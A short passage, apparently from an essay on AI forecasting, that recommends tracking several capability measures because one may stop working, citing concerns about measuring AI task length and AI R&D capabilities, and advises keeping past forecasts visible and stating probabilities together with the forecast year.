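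Naming several such measures is safer, since any one of them may stop working. In December 2025 Kokotajlo feared that by 2027 METR would have basically given up measuring the length of tasks that AI can do, because long tasks are so expensive to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Without a replacement chosen in advance, forecasters on both sides will be free to pick whichever measure suits them.

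Forecasters should keep their old forecasts easy to find, preferably beside the new ones, and someone else should grade them. This won't help much with people who only see a headline, but forecasters can at least put the probability in the same sentence as the year, so that a journalist would have to cut the sentence to quote one without the other.
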